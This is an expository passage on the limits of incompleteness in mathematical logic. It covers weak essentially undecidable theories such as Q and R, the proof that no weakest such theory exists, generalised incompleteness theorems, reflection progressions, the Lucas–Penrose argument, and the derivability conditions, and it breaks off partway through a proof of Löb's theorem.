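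Because Q has only seven axioms, its undecidability carries over to much weaker theories. Pure logic in the language of arithmetic proves "if the seven axioms hold, then B" exactly when Q proves B, so if pure logic were decidable, Q would be too. Since Q is undecidable, this gives another proof of the negative answer to Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*. The same reasoning shows that a theory is undecidable if some consistent extension of it in the same language interprets Q.

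Grzegorczyk and Konrad Zdanowski proved that Grzegorczyk's theory of strings is essentially undecidable, so a theory does not have to be about numbers to have this property. Its language has two constants for single letters and an operation that joins two strings. The axioms state that joining is associative, that the two letters differ, and that neither letter can be made by joining two strings. A final axiom states that if a string is cut in two places, either the cuts coincide or there is a piece between them. According to Cheng (2019), in *Finding the Limit of Incompleteness I*, several logicians later showed that the theory interprets Q, and Q also interprets the theory.

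Adjunctive set theory, a very small theory of sets, behaves in the same way. It says only that there is an empty set and that, for any sets x and y, some set contains the members of x together with y itself. To start building numbers, one can take the empty set as zero and add x to its own members to form the successor of x, although addition and multiplication take more work. This theory and Q also interpret each other. Using axioms about strings or sets instead of numbers therefore does not avoid the limit.

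### Theories that can be complete

Some useful theories are complete or have complete, decidable extensions. The usual way to prove this is to eliminate quantifiers, meaning the words "every" and "some". Over the real numbers, the statement "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c, which no longer mentions x. If every quantifier can be eliminated this way, any sentence reduces to comparisons of particular numbers, such as 9 ≥ 8, which a program can check.

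Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition on the natural numbers, needs extra symbols for divisibility by 2, by 3 and so on before every formula can be rewritten without quantifiers. For example, "some y satisfies y + y = x" becomes "x is divisible by 2". It follows that every set of numbers definable in the theory is periodic from some point on. The set of square numbers is not, so the theory cannot define it. Multiplication is therefore undefinable too, because a formula for multiplication would also give one for the squares.

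Multiplication without addition also has a complete, effectively axiomatized theory, as Cheng points out in the 2020 survey. But the theory of the natural numbers with both operations is undecidable, because the two together can encode sequences of numbers, and therefore the steps of a computation.

A theory can include both addition and multiplication and still be complete and decidable, as the theory of the real numbers is. Tarski used the decidability of the reals to show that elementary Euclidean geometry is complete as well. No formula picks out the natural numbers among the reals, but formulas can do so among the integers and the rational numbers. An integer is a natural number exactly when it is the sum of four squares of integers, and Julia Robinson found a more complicated formula for the rationals in 1949. The theories of the integers and the rationals are therefore undecidable,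 and for neither can a program list true axioms that prove every true sentence.

### Q and its seven axioms

Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson proved that removing any one axiom from Q leaves a theory with a complete, decidable extension. This is not hard to check directly. For each axiom, the table gives a structure in which that axiom fails and the other six hold. The symbol ∞ stands for an extra object that is its own successor.

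| Axiom of Q | A structure that satisfies only the other six |
|---|---|
| If Sx = Sy, then x = y | The numbers 0 and 1, with 1 in place of any larger result |
| 0 is not a successor | A single object 0, with S0 = 0 |
| Every number except 0 is a successor | The real numbers from 0 upwards, with Sx = x + 1 |
| x + 0 = x | The natural numbers and ∞; x + y is always ∞; x · y is 0 if y = 0 and ∞ otherwise |
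| x + Sy = S(x + y) | The natural numbers; x + y is always x; x · y is always 0 |
| x · 0 = 0 | The natural numbers and ∞, with ordinary addition (∞ plus anything is ∞); x · y is always ∞ |
| x · Sy = (x · y) + x | The natural numbers with ordinary addition; x · y is always 0 |

A program can decide every sentence about each of these structures, because two are finite, one reduces to the theory of the real numbers, and the others reduce to Presburger arithmetic. The sentences true in each structure therefore form a complete, decidable extension of the remaining six axioms.

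The result depends on how one writes the axioms. Pakhomov and colleagues observe that any finite list of axioms can be joined into a single axiom with "and". Deleting that axiom leaves only pure logic, so every finitely axiomatized, essentially undecidable theory is minimal in this sense when written this way. One can also weaken Q without deleting an axiom, by restricting the laws of addition and multiplication to numbers that are not their own successors. The resulting theory proves less than Q but is still essentially undecidable. A fair comparison should depend on what a theory proves and not on how its axioms are listed, and comparison by interpretation has this property.

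### R and the theories below it

The theory R is strictly weaker than Q when theories are compared by interpretation. Its axioms give the correct values of m + n and m · n for all particular numbers m and n, and state that m ≠ n whenever m and n differ. For each particular n, they also state that any x ≤ n is one of 0, 1, …, n, and that every x satisfies x ≤ n or n ≤ x. These axioms are enough to represent every computable function.

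R cannot interpret Q. Interpreting Q in R would require proving only the translations of Q's seven axioms and a few facts about the translation itself, so it would use only finitely many axioms of R. Any finite set of R's axioms has a finite model (a finite structure in which those axioms are true), because it mentions only numbers up to some bound. The interpretation would turn that model into a finite model of Q, but Q has only infinite models. Albert Visser showed that an effectively axiomatized theory with finitely many symbols is interpretable in R exactly when each finite set of its axioms has a finite model.

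Cheng describes a variant of R that omits the addition facts but is still essentially undecidable. It has three groups of axioms: the multiplication facts, the inequalities m ≠ n, and the statements that x ≤ n holds exactly when x is one of 0, 1, …, n. Dropping any one of these groups destroys essential undecidability. Without the multiplication facts, one can read x · y as x + y and obtain a decidable theory. Without the inequalities, a structure with only one element satisfies the remaining axioms, and without the statements about ≤, the real numbers satisfy them.

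Whether a theory is essentially undecidable can also depend on whether ≤ is a basic symbol or an abbreviation. Suppose one removes from R only the axioms that say x ≤ n or n ≤ x. If ≤ is a basic symbol, the real numbers satisfy the remaining axioms when x ≤ y is taken to be false for all x and y, so the reduced theory has a decidable extension. If x ≤ y abbreviates "adding some z to x gives y", that example no longer works, because such a z exists for any two real numbers. Alan Cobham found that, with this definition, the reduced theory interprets R and is essentially undecidable.

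Emil Jeřábek showed that a theory can represent all computable functions, including the partly undefined ones, without interpreting R. His example has a constant for each number and a function symbol for each computable function. Its axioms are the inequalities between constants for different numbers and all true equations of the form f(n) = m. The theory represents all computable functions by construction, so the argument about inseparable sets shows that it is essentially undecidable.

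The hard part is showing that R cannot be translated into this theory. In R, the numbers up to 1000 form a long chain, in which each number is less than all later ones. They contain no cycle, in which x is less than y, y is less than z, and z is less than x. Jeřábek extended the theory to one in which quantifiers can be eliminated, and proved that any relation definable there that contains a long enough chain also contains such cycles. A translation of R would give an order with arbitrarily long chains and no cycles, so none exists.

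Cheng obtained many more theories below R by keeping even less. Any pair of recursively inseparable sets A and B gives such a theory, in a language with 0, successor and one property P. Its axioms state that the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are all different, that P(n) holds for each n in A, and that P(n) fails for each n in B. In any consistent, effectively axiomatized extension, a program can list the numbers for which P is provable and those for which it is refutable, and the two sets are disjoint. If together they covered all the numbers, the first set would be decidable and would separate A from B, which is impossible, so some P(n) remains undecided. The theory has no addition, multiplication or order. R interprets it, but it does not interpret R.

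Cheng later removed the quantifiers as well. In propositional logic with infinitely many basic sentences p₀, p₁, p₂, …, the theory that asserts pₙ for n in A and denies it for n in B is essentially incomplete. It uses no arithmetic beyond the numbering of the basic sentences. The undecidability comes entirely from the axioms, which an algorithm can list but no algorithm can consistently extend to decide every pₙ.

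No essentially undecidable theory below R is finitely axiomatizable. By Visser's result, a finitely axiomatized theory below R would have a finite model, and the sentences true in that model would form a complete, decidable extension of the theory. Any weaker examples that are finitely axiomatized must therefore lie outside the theories below R.

### There is no weakest theory

Theories were known to exist below R, but it was open whether there is a weakest one. Pakhomov and colleagues proved that there is none, answering a question posed by Cheng. An essentially undecidable theory is minimal if no essentially undecidable theory lies strictly below it, and it is a minimum if every essentially undecidable theory interprets it. Both definitions are restricted here to effectively axiomatized theories with finitely many symbols.

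A minimal theory would also be a minimum. A minimal theory U and any other essentially undecidable theory V can be combined into a theory whose language has the symbols of both and a new sentence symbol P. Its axioms are "if P, then A" for each axiom A of U, and "if not P, then B" for each axiom B of V. U interprets the combined theory by translating P as something true and giving V's symbols any meaning. V interprets it similarly, translating P as something false.

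The combined theory is essentially undecidable. If it had a consistent, decidable extension, at least one of P and its negation could be added to that extension without making it inconsistent, and adding one sentence cannot make a decidable theory undecidable. This would give a consistent, decidable theory that interprets U or V, which is impossible. Since U is minimal and interprets the combined theory, the combined theory must interpret U. V interprets the combined theory, so V also interprets U. Since V was arbitrary, U is a minimum. To rule out minimal theories, it is therefore enough to show that there is no minimum.

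The proof for finitely axiomatized theories is short and uses a theory called TN, for "theory of a number", with ten axioms about an order that starts at 0. Every object other than 0 is a successor, and the usual rules for addition and multiplication hold. Unlike Q, TN allows the order to be finite. For example, the numbers from 0 to 10 satisfy TN if the successor of 10 is 10 and every sum or product above 10 is replaced by 10.

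Let σ be an existential sentence, which states that some number passes a mechanical test. "Program e halts on input x" is an example, where the number that passes is the code of a completed run. The theory [σ] consists of TN and one further axiom, which states that the order contains an object with such a number below it. (One first rewrites σ so that the test never involves anything larger than that object.)

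Suppose now that M is a minimum among the finitely axiomatized, essentially undecidable theories. There are three cases:

- If σ is true, then [σ] has a finite model, because the numbers up to some point past the passing number satisfy it. If [σ] interpreted M, then M would have a finite model as well and could not be essentially undecidable. So [σ] does not interpret M.
- If σ is false and [σ] is consistent, the order cannot stop at 10 or at any other ordinary number, since no number below it passes the test. [σ] then proves all the axioms of R and is essentially undecidable. It is finitely axiomatized, so it interprets M.
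- If [σ] is inconsistent, it proves everything and trivially interprets M. By the first case, σ must be false.

So σ is false exactly when [σ] interprets M. Because M has finitely many axioms, a program can list every σ for which [σ] interprets M by trying every translation and searching for proofs of the translated axioms. It could therefore list the false existential sentences. A program can also list the true ones by looking for numbers that pass the test. With both lists, a program could decide every existential sentence, including every sentence about halting. Turing's theorem rules this out, so M does not exist.

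The argument fails for theories with infinitely many axioms, because no finite search can confirm an interpretation that has to prove all of them. The general proof uses a slightly modified version of a decidable theory that Antoni Janiczak described in 1953. The theory concerns objects sorted into groups, with at most one group of each finite size and arbitrarily many large groups. For each n, the sentence "there is a group of exactly n + 1 objects" can be true or false regardless of which of the others are true. Every sentence of the theory is equivalent to a logical combination of finitely many of these sentences, which a program can find.

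Given an essentially undecidable theory U, Pakhomov and colleagues construct a theory of switches that does not interpret U. They go through all translations of U one by one. With finitely many switches fixed, Janiczak's theory is still decidable, so it cannot interpret U and must fail to prove the translation of some theorem of U. The translated theorem involves only finitely many switches. The construction leaves these free, except for the ones already considered, and reserves a switch further along for later use. Some setting of the free switches makes the translated theorem false, so this translation cannot be an interpretation.

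The reserved switches form an infinite decidable set, which contains a pair of recursively inseparable sets. Turning on the switches in one and off those in the other gives a theory that is essentially undecidable but does not interpret U. Combining this theory with U using P, as above, gives an essentially undecidable theory strictly below U. Cheng notes that the construction is mechanical, so a program can take any essentially undecidable theory and produce a strictly weaker one.

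Pakhomov and colleagues also give a second proof, which compares the complexity of two questions. In 1958, Joseph Shoenfield showed how to turn any set that a program can list into a theory that is essentially undecidable if the set is undecidable, and decidable otherwise. If M were a minimum, the set would be undecidable exactly when this theory interpreted M. That one theory interprets another is a Σ₃ statement, because it has the form "there is a translation such that for every theorem there is a proof". But no Σ₃ formula defines the programs that list undecidable sets, so M cannot exist.

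### What takes the place of a threshold

Textbooks often introduce the first incompleteness theorem with a base theory such as Q or R, but no base theory gives an exact condition for essential incompleteness. An exact condition would require a theory M such that a consistent, effectively axiomatized theory is essentially incomplete if and only if it interprets M. Such an M would be a minimum, which the theorem of Pakhomov and colleagues rules out. For any essentially undecidable M, interpreting M is sufficient for essential incompleteness, but some essentially incomplete theories do not interpret M.

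There is still a sharp distinction between theories that have a complete, consistent, effectively axiomatized extension and theories that do not. The second group has no lowest member, just as there is no smallest positive fraction. There is also no general test for membership. Cheng proved that essential undecidability is a Π₃-complete property of theories, meaning it is as hard to decide as any property a Π₃ formula can define. Neither a halting oracle nor the next oracle above it could decide it for all theories.

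Whether a minimal theory exists depends on how theories are ordered. Cheng (2024), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness*, lists several senses of "minimal" and finds that minimal theories exist if one counts axioms or deletes them one at a time, but not if one compares theories by interpretation or Turing reducibility. Cheng takes the negative results as evidence that incompleteness is ubiquitous among formal theories, but concedes that the theories involved may be less natural than PA or set theory. A theory built from switches to avoid every translation of U shows that there is no weakest case, but nobody would choose it as a basis for mathematics. For theories in actual use, Q and R remain convenient tests, though a theory that fails them may still be essentially incomplete.

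Gödel's and Rosser's proofs give a mechanical way to find an undecided sentence. A theory is called effectively inseparable if a single program can do this for every consistent, effectively axiomatized extension of the theory, given a program that lists the extension's axioms. Even the very weak theories Q and R have this property. Some essentially undecidable theories lack it, including those that Shoenfield's construction produces from undecidable sets that are easier than the halting problem. Every consistent, effectively axiomatized extension of these theories still leaves some sentence undecided, but no single program can find one for all of them.

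There is no weakest theory with this stronger property either. Cheng reports that a program can turn any effectively inseparable theory into a strictly weaker one that is still effectively inseparable, and that there is no minimal one even among those with finitely many axioms. So if a program can produce undecided sentences for a theory, there is always a weaker theory for which a program can do the same.

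Recursive inseparability is an intermediate case. A theory is recursively inseparable if no decidable set contains all the sentences it proves and none of those it refutes, which is a stronger condition than essential undecidability. Cheng could not prove that combining two such theories by means of P always gives another, so the method of Pakhomov and colleagues did not settle whether a minimal recursively inseparable theory exists under interpretation.

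## Reasoners that are not effective formal theories

The first incompleteness theorem fails without the assumption that a program can list the axioms. True arithmetic, the theory of all true arithmetical sentences, is a counterexample because it is consistent and complete. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines true arithmetic, so no program could list it, even with a halting oracle or any of the further oracles in the sequence.

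Kikuchi and Kurahashi (2017) note in *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for Σn-Definable Theories of Arithmetic* that true arithmetic is also the only complete extension of PA that is ω-consistent. Every other complete and consistent extension proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number.

Most reasoners of interest are less extreme than true arithmetic. A mathematician can keep accepting new axioms, a program can correct its earlier answers, and a human mind may not follow a program.

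### Theories defined by a formula

Adding all true Π₁ sentences to PA as axioms gives a theory that settles every question about halting, because "program e runs forever on input x" is a Π₁ sentence. No program can list the theory's axioms, but an arithmetical formula defines them, so the theory is incomplete by Salehi's theorem.

A more general theorem replaces the assumption that the theory proves only truths with a graded notion of soundness. A theory is Σₙ-sound if it proves no false Σₙ sentence. If a theory T extends PA, is Σₙ-sound and has axioms that a Σₙ₊₁ formula defines, then T leaves some Πₙ₊₁ sentence undecided. In symbols:

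T ⊇ PA, Ax(T) ∈ Σₙ₊₁, T is Σₙ-sound ⟹ there is φ ∈ Πₙ₊₁ with T ⊬ φ and T ⊬ ¬φ

Kikuchi and Kurahashi proved this, and Salehi and Seraji (2015) proved it independently in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, using only Q in place of PA. The case n = 0 is Rosser's form of the first incompleteness theorem, because Σ₀-soundness amounts to consistency. The case n = 1 covers PA with all true Π₁ sentences added, so this theory must leave some Π₂ sentence undecided. Every Π₂ sentence is equivalent to the statement that a certain program halts on every input, so there is a program for which the theory cannot decide whether it halts on every input.

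The proof reduces the general case to Rosser's argument. It first adds all true Πₙ sentences to T. The enlarged theory T′ is consistent, since otherwise T would prove the negation of a true Πₙ sentence, which is a false Σₙ sentence.

The next step is to rewrite the axioms so that T′ can prove which sentences are axioms. Under a Σₙ₊₁ definition, a sentence A is an axiom if A and some number k together satisfy a Πₙ condition. William Craig's trick replaces A with "A and k = k", so that the axiom itself contains k. Whether a sentence is an axiom is now a Πₙ question, and T′ proves the correct answer to all such questions. T′ then neither proves nor refutes its Rosser sentence, "every proof of this sentence has a smaller proof of its negation", so T does not decide it either.

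Consistency is enough only for n = 0. A program with a halting oracle can build a complete, consistent extension of PA that has a Σ₂ definition. Since this extension is complete, the theorem for n = 1 implies that it is not Σ₁-sound. It therefore proves that a particular program halts, although that program runs forever. The oracle does not prevent this, because a false claim that a program halts need not contradict PA.

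Salehi and Seraji generalised this example by showing that, for every n, Q has a complete extension that is Σₙ-sound and has a Σₙ₊₂ definition. The theorem requires Σₙ₊₁-soundness for theories with such definitions, so this requirement cannot be weakened to Σₙ-soundness.

For some of these theories there is also no mechanical way to find an undecided sentence. Call a theory n-consistent if it satisfies the requirement of ω-consistency for Σₙ sentences. For theories that extend Q, this is equivalent to Σₙ-soundness when n ≤ 2 and weaker when n ≥ 3. Every n-consistent extension of Q with a Σₙ₊₁ definition leaves some Πₙ₊₁ sentence undecided. The proof has two cases. If the theory decides every Πₙ sentence, n-consistency ensures that it decides them correctly, and the previous theorem gives an undecided sentence. Otherwise, some Πₙ sentence is undecided.

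This proof does not establish which case applies, and Salehi and Seraji showed that this limitation is largely unavoidable. For n ≥ 3, no program can turn every definition of such a theory into a Πₙ₊₁ sentence that the theory leaves undecided, even if the program can use the n-th oracle in the sequence of halting oracles.

The second incompleteness theorem generalises as well. Kikuchi and Kurahashi proved that a Σₙ-sound extension of PA with a Σₙ₊₁ definition cannot prove its own Σₙ-soundness. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, proved the same result and showed that the soundness hypothesis is also optimal. In the simplest case, their counterexample is a consistent theory that has a Σ₂ definition and proves its own consistency.

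### Adding consistency again and again

Someone who accepts PA presumably also accepts that PA is consistent. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives a stronger theory whose consistency is equally acceptable, so this step can be repeated. PA is stage 0, and each finite stage after it adds the statement that the previous stage is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the consistency of stage ω, and further stages follow for larger ordinals. An ordinal is the length of a well-order, which is an order with no infinite descending sequence.

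Each stage is still an effectively axiomatized theory, as long as a program describes the ordinal. From ω onwards the choice of program matters, because the axiom "stage ω is consistent" must refer to stage ω through some program that lists the stages below it. Two programs can list the same stages even though PA cannot prove that they do.

In 1939, Turing used this freedom to prove that for every true Π₁ sentence φ, there is a description of ω + 1 for which stage ω + 1 proves φ. Let φ be the claim that every number passes a certain test. We write a program p that lists the stages to be combined at ω. At step n, p checks the numbers up to n. If they all pass, it lists stage n. If one fails, it lists the stage right after the one p itself describes. It can refer to that stage because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own code.

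Since φ is true, p never finds a failure and describes the ordinary stage ω. If φ were false, stage ω would include the stage after it and so have its own consistency as an axiom, which would make it inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. This reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in PA, so PA proves "if stage ω is consistent, then φ". Stage ω + 1 has the consistency of stage ω as an axiom, so it proves φ.

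The proof gives us no new way to find out whether φ is true. To trust stage ω + 1, we need to know that p describes ω, and we know that only if we already know φ. The construction works for a false φ as well, but then stage ω + 1 proves φ because it is inconsistent. No single description works for all true Π₁ sentences, because the resulting theory would be consistent, effectively axiomatized and able to prove every one of them, which contradicts the first incompleteness theorem.

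Turing also considered adding local reflection, which is stronger than consistency. For a theory T, it adds the axiom "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A. Turing conjectured that repeating this step would eventually yield every true arithmetical sentence. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 but proved it for uniform reflection, which adds the axiom "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)" for each formula A(x). This result is known as Feferman's completeness theorem, and the progression needs only ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

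Feferman's own proof is difficult and not widely known. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a simpler one, which starts by turning a sentence φ into an order L. If φ is false, some infinite list of numbers shows that it is false. A program can generate finite attempts at such a list, discard any that contain a mistake, and arrange the rest in the order L, which has an infinite descending sequence exactly when some attempt can continue forever. L is therefore a well-order exactly when φ is true.

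PA together with induction along L proves φ, because this induction principle rules out an infinite descending sequence. The theory obtained by repeating uniform reflection along L, with one further stage, proves the induction principle and therefore φ. The argument uses Löb's theorem and never assumes that L is a well-order, so a false sentence also has a "proof" of this kind. In that case, L contains an infinite descending sequence, and the theory built along it proves a falsehood.

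The unprovable information is now contained in the claim that L is a well-order. No arithmetical formula can identify the programs that describe well-orders. Combined with the translation from φ to L, such a formula would define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem.

The new method also shows how long the progression must be. If we allow every program whose output PA proves to be a linear order, a well-order of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence. For example, every true Π₃ sentence is provable along some description of ω + 1. Length ωⁿ is not always enough, even for true Π₂ₙ sentences. With the more restrictive system of ordinal notations that Turing and Feferman used, the known upper bound for Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentences is ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1.

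Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as essentially negative, because it means that the number of times one must repeat reflection to prove a sentence does not, in general, measure the sentence's strength. Cleverly chosen descriptions of ordinals have information built into them that makes even very strong sentences provable after few repetitions. With natural descriptions, which lack such information, the number of repetitions needed to obtain a theory does reflect the theory's strength.

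### Guesses that may be revised

A reasoner might also give up certainty. In 1965, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each published a paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* on computation that may revise its output. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965), a program answers a yes-or-no question with a sequence of guesses. It may change its answer any finite number of times, and only the last answer has to be correct.

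Halting is decidable in this sense. The program starts with "no", runs program e on input x, and changes its answer to "yes" if the run ends, so it revises its answer at most once. If e runs forever on x, "no" is correct from the start, but the finite part of the run seen so far does not confirm it. A program that could always indicate when its answer was final would solve the halting problem in the ordinary sense.

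Putnam proved that the questions decidable by trial and error are exactly those that have both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ definition. A program with a halting oracle decides the same questions, but it also signals when its answer is final. Neither method can decide whether any given program halts on every input, so allowing revision moves the limit to a higher level but does not remove it. If the number of revisions has a fixed bound that applies to every input, trial and error can decide only questions that combine finitely many listable sets by "and", "or" and "not".

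Robert Jeroslow applied this idea to theories in 1975. Consider a reasoner that accepts or rejects sentences and revises each verdict only finitely often. Suppose that the sentences it finally accepts form a consistent theory that contains PA and all its own logical consequences. Jeroslow's theorem says that some true Π₁ sentence is missing from this theory. Yet a program can decide every Π₁ sentence by trial and error, just as it decides halting. It can settle those questions correctly in the limit, but it cannot also settle which sentences follow from PA and the correct answers. (Logical induction, which comes up later in connection with agents, revises probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.)

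### The argument that minds escape the limits

Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorems to argue that the human mind is not a machine. John Lucas published the best-known version in 1961, and Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that some machine outputs exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mind can prove. Then some effectively axiomatized theory F has exactly these sentences as its arithmetical theorems.
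2. The mind proves only true sentences, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its own Gödel sentence.
4. The mind can see that this sentence is true.
5. The mind can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The first step only states the view under attack, with "machine" understood as a Turing machine, as the Church–Turing thesis allows. The second step is false of actual people, who make mistakes and hold inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of the argument usually mean an idealized mind with unlimited time and no errors, and we can grant them this idealization. The third step is a theorem.

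The argument fails at the fourth step. Gödel's proof shows that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mind would have to know that F is consistent. The second step implies only that whatever theory matches the mind is consistent, and the mind may be unable to recognise F as that theory.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) gives an example of how hard it can be to know that a theory is consistent. Let F be PA with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, so PA would refute it if it were false. Given that PA proves no falsehoods, F is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, so nobody knows whether F is consistent.

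Lucas and Penrose could reply that an idealized mind might settle the Riemann hypothesis. But their argument needs the mind to recognise the consistency of any theory that might match it, and Koellner objects that the argument cannot assume the mind can do this for every theory. A program e runs forever on x exactly when PA stays consistent when we add the sentence "e does not halt on x". A mind that could always tell whether a theory is consistent could therefore solve the halting problem, which no machine can do, so the premise would already contain the conclusion that the mind is not a machine.

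Even someone who knows that F is consistent cannot conclude that every sentence one might call a Gödel sentence of F is true. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) considers all Π₁ sentences that a theory proves equivalent to their own unprovability. They are all true only if the theory remains consistent when we add the statement of its consistency. For example, PA with the negation of Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, and so proves that 0 = 1 is provable in it. It also refutes 0 = 1, so it proves "0 = 1 if and only if 0 = 1 is unprovable". By this definition 0 = 1 is a Gödel sentence of the theory, but it is false.

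A weaker conclusion does follow, and Gödel drew it in a 1951 lecture. If the mind can prove that all theorems of F are true, it can also prove that F is consistent, which F itself cannot prove. So the mind cannot prove the soundness of any theory that matches it, but such a theory might still exist.

### Gödel's disjunction

In the same lecture Gödel argued that either no machine matches the mind in arithmetic, or some arithmetical truths are absolutely undecidable, meaning that the idealized mind can neither prove nor refute them. He believed that the first was true and the second false, but he claimed to have established only that at least one of them is true.

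The informal proof assumes that a theory F proves exactly the sentences that the mind proves. The mind proves only truths, so F does too, and by the first incompleteness theorem some true sentence is unprovable in F. Its negation is false, so F can't prove that either. The mind can therefore neither prove nor refute the sentence.

Checking this reasoning requires explicit principles about what the idealized mind can prove. Koellner uses a system called EA_T, largely based on work by William Reinhardt. It adds to PA a truth predicate and an operator K, where K(A) means that the mind can prove A. In EA_T, the mind can prove all logical truths, and if it can prove both A and "if A, then B", it can prove B. Everything the mind can prove is true, and if it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A. The truth predicate applies only to sentences that do not contain it.

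These are strong assumptions, since most logical truths are too long for any person to read. Koellner doubts that this idealization is justified but grants it to make Lucas and Penrose's case easier. The more the system assumes about the mind's abilities, the more significant it is if the system still cannot prove that the mind is not a machine.

Reinhardt showed that EA_T proves Gödel's disjunction. The next question is whether EA_T also rules out the possibility that the mind is a machine. The table lists three versions of that possibility. In the table, Fₑ is the set of theorems of the theory whose axioms are listed by program e, and "K = Fₑ" means that the mind can prove exactly the arithmetical sentences in Fₑ.

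| Claim | In symbols | Status in EA_T |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Consistent with EA_T (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some machine matches it | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Consistent with EA_T (Timothy Carlson) |
| The mind can prove of a particular machine that it matches the mind | ∃e K(K = Fₑ) | EA_T refutes it (Reinhardt) |

The first row means that EA_T cannot prove the first half of Gödel's disjunction. It is consistent with EA_T that the mind is a machine and even knows that it is one, but EA_T proves that the mind cannot know which machine it is. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have mistaken a proof of this last point for a proof that the mind is not a machine.

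Penrose published a different argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which does not require knowing in advance that F is consistent. Suppose that I am F, and let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". Then everything F proves is true, and so is the added axiom, so F′ is sound and its Gödel sentence is true. I have now proved "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true". If I am F, then F proves this conditional too, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. No sound theory can prove its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F.

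This argument applies truth and provability to sentences about truth and provability, which EA_T doesn't allow. David Chalmers and Stewart Shapiro pointed out that the argument's principles are inconsistent unless restricted. A system for assessing the argument must therefore permit such sentences without allowing paradoxes like "this sentence is not true".

Koellner used DTK, a system that extends a theory of truth by Feferman. DTK has a predicate, "determinate", that separates sentences that are true or false from paradoxical ones. If A is determinate, then "A is true" is equivalent to A in DTK. When DTK proves a sentence, one may conclude that the mind can prove it, but only if DTK also proves that the sentence is determinate. All arithmetical sentences are determinate.

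In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner proved that Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK and that Penrose's new argument is invalid there. If DTK proves no false arithmetical sentences, it can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Adding stronger principles about what the mind can prove does not settle either half, and Koellner gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would.

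These independence results concern only arithmetical sentences. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, point out that DTK does prove that no theory matches the mind on all sentences of DTK's language, including those about truth and provability. But this statement is not determinate, so DTK cannot also prove that it is true or that the mind can prove it.

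Corradini and Galvan also show that if a theory F matches the mind on arithmetical sentences, there is a specific sentence outside arithmetic that the mind can prove and F cannot. They conclude that the mind and a machine must differ somewhere. The result does not show that the mind is better at mathematics, since it leaves open whether F can prove arithmetical sentences that the mind cannot.

For that last case they add a corollary that the mind could not prove F consistent. The proof wrongly assumes that a consistent theory proves only true arithmetical sentences. PA with the negation of Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, so a mind that can prove PA consistent can also prove this theory consistent. Yet the theory proves the negation of Con(PA), which the mind cannot prove because it is false. The corollary does hold with "sound" in place of "consistent", because a mind that could prove F sound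 could also prove every arithmetical theorem of F.

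## What the unprovability of consistency depends on

The arguments about minds relied on the fact that a theory cannot prove its own consistency. Yet a theory can prove some sentences that look like statements of its consistency, such as the one built from Rosser's predicate. These sentences differ from the unprovable ones because their provability predicates do not meet the requirements of the proof that consistency is unprovable.

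### The derivability conditions

The notation □A stands for the sentence that applies T's provability predicate to the code of A, so □A means "A is provable in T". The symbol ⊢ means "proves". The derivability conditions must hold for all sentences A and B.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A | If T proves A, then T proves that A is provable |
| D2 | T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | T proves that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, so is B |
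| D3 | T ⊢ □A → □□A | T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable |

Hilbert and Bernays used a more complicated list in their 1939 proof, and Löb gave the conditions this form in 1955.

For the ordinary provability predicate, D1 holds because checking a proof is a finite computation, which T can reproduce. D2 holds if T can prove that any two proofs can be joined, since joining a proof of "if A, then B" to a proof of A and adding the line B gives a proof of B.

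D3 is harder to prove because T itself has to prove the general fact behind D1. Salehi remarks that few books include the proof. The usual proof shows that T proves σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ, and D3 follows because □A is a Σ₁ sentence. This method works in IΣ₁, the fragment of PA that has induction only for Σ₁ formulas. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) reports that it is an open problem whether this principle also holds in S¹₂, a much weaker theory used to study efficient computation. Proofs for S¹₂ use a narrower class of sentences.

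### The proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose T proves □A → A. To show that T proves A, take a fixed point G for which T proves "G if and only if (□G → A)". Informally, G means "if this sentence is provable, then A".

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | Hypothesis |
| 2 | G → (□G → A) | Fixed point |
| 3 | □(G → (□G → A)) | Line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □G → □(□G → A) | Line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □G → (□□G → □A) | Line 4 and D2 |
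| 6 | □G → □□G | D3 |
| 7 | □G → □A | Lines 5 and 6 |
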